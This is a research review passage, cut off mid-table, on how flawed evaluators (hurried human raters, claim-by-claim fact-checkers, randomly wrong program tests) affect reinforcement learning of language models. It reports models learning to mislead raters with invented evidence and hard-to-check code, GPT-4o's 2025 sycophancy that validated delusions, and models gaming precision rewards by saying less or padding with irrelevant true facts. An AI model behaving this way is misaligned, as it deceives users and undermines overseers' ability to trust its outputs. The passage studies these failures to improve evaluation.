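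Later evidence on how broadly training generalises is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had more success using AI agents to develop training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents worked on one failure at a time and tried to improve several benchmarks for it. The best methods also reduced the failure on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to provoke it, and in models more than four times larger. Chen and colleagues chose failures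 that public benchmarks can already measure, and contrast these with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's mistakes go unnoticed.

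## Human raters as the evaluator

Commercial developers train their models partly on quick judgements by ordinary people, who make more mistakes than the careful labellers in the previous experiments. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The language model then trains against the reward model, because asking a person about every sampled answer would cost too much. The language model can therefore exploit both people's mistakes and any the reward model adds.

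### Reading questions and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to judge a model's answers, using two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test the dataset provided for the problem, 34 on average.

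Both models had about 7 billion parameters. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models. The specialised one learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments, made without a time limit. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. People checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

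The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the models' answers to 250 questions per dataset. The raters did not know whether an answer came from before or after the RLHF. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. (Reading a whole passage would take most people about 15 minutes, so they had to search for the relevant part.)

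| | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance of wrong answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before, but raters accepted more wrong ones. The increase was about 11 percentage points of all answers with the specialised reading reward, 8 with the general one and 14 in programming. These estimates assume that correctness didn't change. Approvals are accepted wrong answers plus accepted right ones, and rater errors are accepted wrong answers plus rejected right ones, so the rise in accepted wrong answers is half the sum of the rises in approval and error. In programming, this rise accounts for the whole increase in approval.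 With the specialised reading reward, it exceeds the increase in approval, so raters must also have approved fewer right answers.

The researchers calculated the rise in false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions don't explain it. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540), so they hadn't become lazier. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the experiment.

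The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the raters wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed the first test its rater tried.

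The model may not have seen the passage in the reading task, which would weaken that result. The paper's summary of its training data lists only the question and answer options as the model's input. Without the passage, the model would have had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and training could mainly have made its arguments more persuasive. The programming task doesn't have this problem and shows the same pattern, but its reward was a deliberately crude imitation of human checking.

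It is also unclear whether the models could detect that their answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a type of probe on their programming model, and it did little better than guessing. The same type of probe had detected faulty code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared. Mallen and colleagues' probes worked on models that had learned the right answers before learning to give wrong ones. A small model that writes a faulty program may be unable to detect the fault, in which case its activations contain no information about the fault for a probe to find. Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.1, which predicts dishonesty when an evaluator makes learnable mistakes, assumes a much more capable agent.

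### Why the old error rate is too low

As in the canal example, the raters' error rate from before training can underestimate their errors afterwards, even if their skill hasn't changed. Suppose they miss 10% of careless errors and 80% of subtle ones. If the untrained model makes equal numbers of each, they accept 45% of its wrong answers. Training against their verdicts removes careless errors much faster, because the model loses reward for those more often. Once four-fifths of the remaining errors are subtle, the same raters accept 66% of wrong answers. Training can also produce new kinds of error that the raters have never seen, which would make the old rate even less reliable.

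Correcting with the old error rate can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose half of a model's programs are wrong both before and after training, and raters always reject 30% of the correct ones. With the false acceptance rates measured for programming, raters reject 50.2% of all programs before training and about 41% after. They rejected 70.4% of the wrong programs before training. If the developer still uses that figure in the earlier correction formula, the estimated share of wrong programs after training is (41 − 30) / (70.4 − 30), or about 27%, although the true share is still 50%. Using the new figure, 52.1%, gives the correct share, but measuring it requires new labels.

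### Preference training and TruthfulQA

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) looked for side effects of training on general human preferences. They used about 100,000 pairs of replies from conversations with an AI assistant. People had marked the more helpful or less harmful reply in each pair. The researchers trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, first by fine-tuning them to imitate the preferred replies and then by one of two methods that use both replies in each pair. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% in relative terms (for example, from 40% to 30%).

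Most of the fall came from the first step, in which the models only imitated preferred replies. The fall is therefore weak evidence that models learn to exploit a reward, but it shows that replies people prefer can be poor examples of truthfulness. The models' average rate of agreement with stereotypes put to them as statements also rose from under 40% to over 80%. Li and colleagues tentatively attribute this rise to sycophancy.

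These results and those of Wen and colleagues came from models that were tiny by current standards, so the measurements are now mainly of historical interest. But a much larger model went wrong in a similar way in 2025.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon reported that it praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions cases in which it supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

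The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI was already combining rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply gets a higher total reward as long as user approval has less than 40% of the weight. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the frank reply still scores 0.4 higher on the primary reward.

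OpenAI's tests before the release looked good. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who were given the new model seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward, so a model that had learned to flatter people would be expected to do well. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

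By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy in its release process and to block releases over problems such as deception or hallucination, even when A/B tests look good.

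This account comes from OpenAI itself, which called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not report an experiment isolating the effect of the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Still, user approval was part of both the reward and the final test, and the only warning before release came from people who judged the model in another way.

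### Sycophancy in 2026

Some of the best-known failures of earlier models have almost disappeared. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 to repeat tests behind 50 widely cited findings. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 44% had expired and another 34% had weakened.

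Fabricated references are a clear example. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent a reference. Turner's commentary on the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026), describes the rate for the best models as at or approaching zero.

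Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But only three of all 50 findings had grown stronger, and one of them was that models praise work more when the user has said they like it. Part of this difference may be due to what developers can check. They can use a program to look up a reference and an answer key to see that a model was right before it gave in, but they have no answer key for the quality of a poem. Queen and Zou measured finished models, not their training, so their study can't confirm this explanation.

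Other recent work also finds that models flatter people when giving opinions. Rajtmajer (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested seven models on posts from two Reddit forums, one where people ask whether they behaved badly and one for unpopular opinions. Each model judged the same post twice, once as someone else's and once as the user's own. When the post was the user's own, the models consistently softened or withheld criticism, most of all if the user seemed lonely or distressed. They often became non-committal instead of agreeing outright, so a test that only counts agreement would miss much of the effect. Because the models judged the same post more frankly when it was a stranger's, this test comes closer than most to showing a model saying something other than what it believes.

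Models can also give in to users on factual claims. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users kept insisting on a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed the claim, and some models alternated between accepting and rejecting it.

Information about the user can also make a model more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) reports an experiment with two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Giving a model a stored profile of the user usually produced the largest increase in excessive agreement, 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had also seen memory make GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. A test that starts every conversation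 without earlier context will miss this effect.

### Better-informed raters

If raters' mistakes cause these problems, better-informed raters should reduce them. The most direct evidence comes from another experiment by Wen and colleagues, which rewarded the same kinds of model for answers and programs that were actually correct, as a perfectly informed rater would. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, raters often said they were unsure, because the training had not rewarded the model for convincing explanations. On the programs, raters' confidence became a better guide to whether the code worked.

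Giving raters more time is not enough by itself. The specialised reading reward model learned from people who had no time limit, yet false acceptance rose by 24 percentage points, about as much as with the general reward model. Those people judged arguments written by humans and GPT-4, so the reward model could still misjudge arguments from the model being trained. The raters in the final test also had only three minutes. A more informative test would have unhurried raters judge the trained model's own answers and would update the reward model during training, but Wen and colleagues didn't run one.

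Having several people rate each answer helps if their mistakes are independent. If each of five raters is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 16% of the time. But if the same invented statistic fools all five, the majority is wrong too, and training can most easily exploit these shared mistakes.

AI can also help raters. A second model might criticise an answer, write tests for a program, or break a long task into parts that a person can check. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Among the papers that Wen and colleagues cite, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a two-turn debate didn't help people with hard reading questions, but Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate did help. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading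 errors, the kind that remain after training against human raters.

An assistant also has its own biases. Another of the three findings that had grown stronger in Queen and Zou's study was that models acting as judges favour their own output. If the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the answer, it may overlook the same errors as the rater.

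## Automatic fact-checkers as the reward for long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of factual statements, more than a rater can look up in a few minutes. One 2023 estimate put the cost of having people check such an answer at about $4. A developer training on thousands of sampled answers therefore needs a program to check them. Because the program looks for evidence on each statement, a confident tone should affect its verdicts less than a hurried rater's, but its accuracy is limited by the evidence it finds.

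### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Two widely used programs, FActScore (2023) and VeriScore (2024), follow much the same steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims. "The Suez Canal opened in 1869 and links the Mediterranean to the Red Sea" becomes two claims.
2. A search program retrieves evidence on each claim. FActScore uses Wikipedia and VeriScore uses Google.
3. A language model reads the evidence and decides whether it supports the claim.
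4. The program divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims. The result is the answer's precision.

The first step, extracting claims from an answer, introduces some noise. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers twice with VeriScore and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

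A bigger problem is that precision ignores what an answer leaves out. Suppose a model makes 20 claims about the canal, 16 of them true, and the checker judges every claim accurately, so precision is 80%. The model then learns to drop every claim it is unsure about, which removes the 4 false claims and 8 of the true ones. Precision rises to 100%, but the reader gets 8 true facts instead of 16.

Researchers often combine precision with a rough measure of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by an expected number, K, and capped at 1. If K is 20, recall in the example falls from 80% to 40%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls from 0.80 to 0.57. But nobody knows how many facts a good answer should contain, so researchers usually set K to the median number of claims in a collection of answers. Amatya and colleagues found that using a different collection could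 shift F1 by more than 0.1 for the same answers.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026; first version August 2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore as a reward in reinforcement learning. They identified two ways for a model to raise its score without giving better answers. It can say less, as in the canal example, or move to a subject where it has safer facts. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. In the extreme case, a model could recite the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question.

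Their reward has a term for precision and one to counter each of these problems:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to keep answers relevant. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

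In the canal example, the first term is 0.76 for the long answer and 0.89 for the short one. The detail term alone would reverse this order only if λ were above about 0.2 (with natural logarithms), and the researchers tried 0.01 and 0.1. With λ and μ both at 0.1, the long answer scores 1.15 and the short one 1.11 if the judge prefers the long answer but not the short one.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 7,000 questions. A larger model wrote the questions, imitating real conversations from a collection called WildChat and questions from outside the test set of LongFact, a factuality benchmark. Llama first wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions and learned to imitate the most precise answer to each. The researchers used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning. They also cut the time VeriScore took per answer from about two minutes to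 under five seconds.

The table gives averages over the six test benchmarks, which include LongFact, AlpacaFact (a set of fact-seeking requests) and a set of biographies. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
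| Imitation only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then precision reward | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Same, with detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Same, with relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three terms (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three terms (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The researchers chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model, so their headline result uses no detail term. Imitation, not the precision reward, made answers less detailed, and reinforcement learning then more than reversed this. Amatya and colleagues suggest this may be because adding 1 to the denominator makes the reward grow with the number of claims even if precision stays the same. Eight true claims out of eight score 0.89, while 16 out of 16 score 0.94. The precision reward did make answers less relevant, and adding the detail term made this worse.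 The answers filled up with general statements that were true but irrelevant.

One example shows how the main model became more precise. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model wrote that its emergency department had over 170,000 visits a year, a figure the researchers marked as false. The trained model wrote only that the department was one of the busiest in the city.

Precision rose by 19 points on LongFact, the benchmark closest to the training questions, which was no more than on the other five. The biggest rise, from 22% to 55%, was on Factory, a set of difficult questions that people had vetted. Factory was also the only benchmark on which GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often. The gain in precision thus extends to questions from other sources, at least as VeriScore measures it. VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final grades, using different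 language models for each. A bias in the method itself, such as giving credit for off-topic facts, would affect both. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that they did not have people validate the results.

### An independent rerun

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this result and those of four other methods. They used the same starting model but only 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and they trained a small add-on to the network instead of all its parameters. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on AlpacaFact, compared with about 20 on each in the original. They recognise that the rerun was too short to refute the original result, but they did find some side effects.

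Accuracy on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, fell from 42% to 24% after the imitation stage and to 23% after training with the fact-checking reward, so the reward did little harm. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju had also found that imitation caused most of the harm in their experiments with human preferences. Here, learning to imitate long, carefully chosen answers made the model worse at short questions. It declined to answer more often and was less accurate when it did answer.

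The rerun also produced more cases like Leon Wildes. Asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 on the precision term. If it had ended after the first statement, the checker would have found no claims and the score would have been zero. The example comes from a run without the relevance term, which could have added at most 0.1, far too little for the shorter reply to score higher. A second run that included the term gave much the same results. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the model's biographies. Other methods that produced long answers had this problem about as often, so the reward may not have caused it, but answers with more filler did receive higher rewards.

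### Checking against what the model already knows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach to omissions. Before training, they had the original model answer each question eight times, split the answers into claims and checked these against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. They removed duplicates and trivial items from the supported claims and used the rest as a checklist for the question. They also used the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true. Reinforcement learning then needed no searches, and computing a reward took about a fifth as long as with FActScore.

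The factual part of the reward has three components. Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer gets right. Checklist precision is the share it gets right among the items it addresses. The third is the average truth estimate for all the claims in the answer. The best weights were ¼, ¼ and ½. (Smaller terms cover readability, format and length.)

Suppose the checklist for the canal question consists of the 16 true claims, the 4 false claims concern other matters, and the truth estimates are perfect. The long answer then earns ¼ + ¼ + ½ × 0.8 = 0.90. The short answer gets full marks for truth but only half for recall, so it earns ⅛ + ¼ + ½ = 0.875. The long answer scores slightly higher, whereas the short one would score higher under a reward based on truth estimates alone.

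The experiments confirm how much the weights matter. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B, a model previously trained only to predict text, and tested it on LongWiki, a set of questions about Wikipedia topics. Training on truth estimates alone raised precision from 44% to 72% but lowered recall from 66% to 37%. Training with the best weights raised precision to 55% and recall to 68%. On LongFact, a language model preferred the answers from training with the best weights to the original model's in 95% of comparisons, and the answers from training on truth estimates alone in 37%.

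On LongFact, precision rose only from 69% to 70%, while recall rose from 61% to 78%, so most of the improvement was in how much the model said. The researchers wrote their LongFact and LongWiki training questions with the benchmarks' own methods but avoided overlap with the test questions, so these two tests are close to held-out tests. The other two benchmarks are further from the training data, and precision rose on both, from 47% to 61% on FActScore's biographies and from 30% to 35% on Factory. Retrieval-based checkers graded the results, so the gains don't depend on the truth estimator that supplied the reward. The main experiments covered the quality of long answers but not skills such as maths and coding.

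This method can only make a model more likely to state what it could already say. The method's truth estimator could also pick up the model's misconceptions, and Li, Wang and colleagues hope to limit this risk by training the estimator on verdicts from Wikipedia.

### All or nothing

The third method, which Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, checks the whole answer during training rather than individual claims. A language model compares the answer with passages from web pages saved beforehand. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction between them and 0 if it finds any. The researchers call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward.

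A binary reward can favor short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, an answer with 20 claims is free of errors only 36% of the time, compared with 66% for one with 8 claims. When the researchers set only a weak penalty on departing from the original model, the trained model earned its reward with short, uninformative answers. A penalty three times as strong prevented this.

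A suitable penalty made the model more selective about what it claimed. In biographies by Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number supported by the evidence fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Across two benchmarks, the share of unsupported claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The model also learned to say "I don't know" to short questions.

The average score on ten tests of general skills, including maths, coding and following instructions, rose from 61.6 to 62.2. Training on VeriScore's precision instead lowered it to 59.6, mostly because the model did worse on open-ended requests, where its score on one benchmark fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Chen, Asai and colleagues mention no relevance term in that comparison, so the precision-trained model is closer to the precision-only row of the table above than to the main model there. They also stopped training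 once any general skill had fallen by more than 10%, so these tests helped choose the final model and its scores on them are slightly inflated.

VeriScore rejects any claim it finds no support for, even a true one, whereas the binary checker accepts any claim that its passages don't contradict, including false claims on matters they don't mention. A model could exploit the binary checker by inventing obscure details. The final test counted unsupported claims as errors, so it would have detected much of this invention, yet the score still improved greatly.

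| | Precision and relevance | Knowledge consistency | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | Written by a model in imitation of WildChat and LongFact | From a question-and-answer forum, plus new questions in the style of LongFact and LongWiki | Real user questions from WildChat |
| Test questions | LongFact and five other benchmarks | LongFact, LongWiki and two other benchmarks | Biographies and WildHallucination |
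| Checker in training | VeriScore | Checklist and truth estimator | Qwen3-32B, looking for contradictions |
| Checker in testing | VeriScore with different models | Retrieval-based checkers | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, claim by claim |

### Mixed results in later comparisons

Other researchers have since had less success with these rewards. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models with VeriScore and, separately, with the binary reward, then measured F1 on five benchmarks. Qwen3-8B's average barely changed, from 65.6 to 65.2 with VeriScore and to 65.8 with the binary reward. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either. The Qwen3-8B result does not necessarily contradict that of Chen, Asai and colleagues, who reported the share of unsupported claims. F1 also counts how many supported claims an answer contains, so a loss of supported claims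 can cancel out a gain in precision.

Luo and colleagues did better with supervised fine-tuning. They used VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and had GPT-5 rewrite the final answer to keep only what the reliable steps supported. After training on these examples, Qwen3-8B scored 69.1 and Llama-3.1-8B 71.8. VeriScore again supplied both the training labels and the final grades, though it ran on GPT-5 in the final test.

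A strict reward can also make a model worse at tasks other than factual questions. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B only when every sentence in its answer had support. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but coverage of the points a good answer should contain fell from 46% to 33%. On creative-writing tasks, which were unlike the training questions, the model's win rate against a fixed rival, as scored by a judge, fell from 21% to 11%. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw no such loss with their all-or-nothing reward, but they didn't test creative writing. Their reward penalized only contradictions, not unsupported claims, and they had tuned the penalty to preserve general skills.

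Wang and colleagues got a better balance by adding up partial rewards for support, relevance and coverage of a checklist specific to each question. Support then rose only to 27%, but coverage reached 50% and the creative-writing rate 29%. Rewarding the checklist alone raised coverage further but reduced the share of fully supported answers to 10%. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this weakness of checklists by also rewarding the fraction of an answer's content that is necessary and correct.

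### Missing, outdated and conflicting evidence

All these scores depend heavily on which sources the checker uses. Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web. Precision fell by about 20 points, and the ranking of the training methods changed. The articles supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web pages had supported, so most of the difference between the two scores comes from the evidence rather than the model being tested.

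Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those rates held for a model with half its claims accepted, its true precision would be about 66%, not 50%. Training on such verdicts discourages many true statements, particularly about subjects with little coverage online. However, the labellers judged the claims by the retrieved evidence, not their own knowledge. The 97% therefore measures how well VeriScore checks claims against its sources, not whether those sources are correct.

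Evidence also goes out of date. If a country elected a new president in August 2025, a checker that relied on Wikipedia from July 2025 would reject the new name and accept the old one. Training on its verdicts would teach the model to give the outdated answer. Human labels have the same problem. *CAAFC* (2026), which describes a fact-checking system, reports 57 cases in one well-known dataset where newer evidence didn't match the evidence behind the label. One claim was labeled "true" based on evidence from 2020, but three language models judged it false when given up-to-date search results.

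Showing a checker the dates of its sources may not stop it from relying on outdated ones. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested whether models that answer questions would stop relying on a document once newer information had replaced it. Telling them the dates had little effect, but when the document stated when it ceased to apply, one model with 72 billion parameters changed its answer in all 50 cases. Checkers use similar models to read evidence, so they may well make the same mistake, though the experiment didn't test them.

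Some claims remain in dispute even with good sources. Estimates of how many workers died digging the Suez Canal, for example, vary enormously. If the search finds only one estimate, the checker will probably accept it. If the search finds several that conflict, VeriScore will treat the claim as unsupported, since it has no "disputed" verdict. A model can avoid the penalty by reporting that estimates differ, which is the best answer, or by leaving the deaths out, and a precision reward treats both as equally good.

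### True claims that mislead

An answer can also mislead without containing a false claim. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built 1,303 test cases by retelling the events in summaries of books and television episodes in a different order. In one summary, a man's violence leads a woman to leave him, and she later goes out with someone else. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

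FActScore had a 50% chance of scoring an accurate summary higher than an altered one, the same as guessing. The best evaluator, GPT-4o mini given the whole text at once, had a 64% chance. Newer models would probably do better, but a better model inside FActScore would not help much, because splitting the text into claims discards the order of events before the model receives it. The binary reward avoids this particular problem by judging the answer as a whole. *EAVer* (2026) likewise proposes having a single agent verify the entire answer, while still searching for evidence.

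*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes misleading truths as a limit of such methods, since readers may infer more than the evidence supports. The survey also found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split into parts. It describes arithmetic as more promising. One system that checks financial claims against company filings accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

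Omission is harder to detect than a changed order. An answer that lists a drug's benefits but none of its side effects can have 100% precision and contradict no source. A checklist catches the omission only if it includes the side effects. Li, Wang and colleagues build their checklist from eight answers by the original model, so if none of those answers mentions the side effects, the trained model is not penalized for omitting them.

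## Program tests that sometimes give the wrong verdict

Researchers can set the evaluator's error rate when they train a model to write computer programs, whereas nobody knows exactly how often a fact-checker is wrong about the claims a model makes during training. They run tests on the model's code and reverse a chosen fraction of the verdicts before the model learns from them. Afterwards they score the trained model with the same tests, without reversing any verdicts. This shows how much evaluator error training can tolerate, if the tests are close to correct.

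### Reversing verdicts at random

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, did this with Qwen3 8B. They trained it on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection and evaluated it on 90 held-out problems from the same collection. Each problem comes with three tests, and a program's reward is the share of tests it passes. The model writes 16 programs for each problem, and training compares them using group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), described at the start.

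The researchers tried four patterns of error. They reversed single verdicts, all three verdicts on one program, one test's verdicts on all 16 programs, or every verdict in the group. Reversing a whole group gave the worst programs the highest rewards. The researchers studied this pattern most thoroughly, with three to six training runs at each error rate.

| Groups reversed | Held-out score | Change, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
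|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The score is the average reward on the held-out problems late in training, and it was 0.487 before training. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model lost less than a point. The confidence intervals allow for losses of 3 or 4 points, however, and they reflect only the variation between training runs. They don't cover the chance that a different 90 problems would have given a different result. (At 50%, the runs differed so much that the interval includes impossible values.)

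The pattern of errors seemed to matter as well as their rate. The best score during training was 0.900 without errors. At an error rate of 10%, it was about 0.89 when each error affected all 16 programs alike and about 0.86 when errors affected programs separately. Another model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar difference, but most of these comparisons are based on one or two runs.

### Why training survives reversed groups

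Suppose the programs in a group have rewards with mean m and standard deviation s, so program i has the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s. Reversing every verdict turns each reward rᵢ into 1 − rᵢ. The mean becomes 1 − m and the standard deviation stays the same, so the new advantage is

((1 − rᵢ) − (1 − m)) / s = −(rᵢ − m) / s = −Aᵢ.

If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p)Aᵢ + p(−Aᵢ) = **(1 − 2p)Aᵢ**.

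In the earlier Suez Canal example with eight answers, accepted answers had an advantage of +0.58 and rejected ones −1.73. If the evaluator reversed the verdicts in 20% of groups (p = 0.2), these advantages would average +0.35 and −1.04. Training would still push the model in the right direction, but only 60% as strongly. At p = 0.5 the push would vanish, and above that the model would learn to write wrong programs.

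The formula describes how a fixed group of programs changes the model on average, not the whole course of training. It is no longer exact once the cap on changes to a word's probability takes effect. The researchers also gave a fixed penalty to programs that weren't in a properly marked code block, and they never reversed this penalty. The model could therefore learn to format its answers even at a 50% error rate, and Plesner and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement at any error rate came from formatting.

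The derivation also suggests why errors on separate programs do more harm. All four patterns shrink the average difference in reward between good and bad programs by the same factor, 1 − 2p. But GRPO compares programs within each group after the errors occur, and separate errors change the ranking. Suppose all eight programs in a group are right. If the evaluator reverses the whole group, every reward is 0 and the model doesn't change. If each program has its own 10% chance of a reversed verdict, there is a 57% chance of at least one error. When there is exactly one, the rejected program gets an advantage of −2.65, so training strongly penalizes a correct program.

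### Youden's index

Real tests rarely make both kinds of error at the same rate. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory that allows the rates to differ. The theory depends on Youden's index, J, the share of right answers the evaluator accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect evaluator has J = 1, and one that tosses a coin has J = 0. The earlier formula for estimating a falsehood rate from an imperfect evaluator's rejections also divides by J. In the example given with that formula, the evaluator accepted 99% of true answers and 75% of false ones, so its J was only 0.24.

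If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a right answer earns J more than a wrong one on average. GRPO divides this difference by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. If w is the share of a model's answers to some question that are wrong, and η is the learning rate, the simplest version of the theory gives

rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)².

When J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. When J is zero the share stays the same, and when J is negative it rises towards 100%. As long as J is positive, a worse evaluator only slows learning, and more training can compensate. Rad and colleagues estimate that an evaluator with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. The equation also implies that a model that never gives a right answer (w = 1) can't start learning, because there are no right answers to reinforce.

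They tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, reversing verdicts independently for each program. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

| J | False acceptance | False rejection | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
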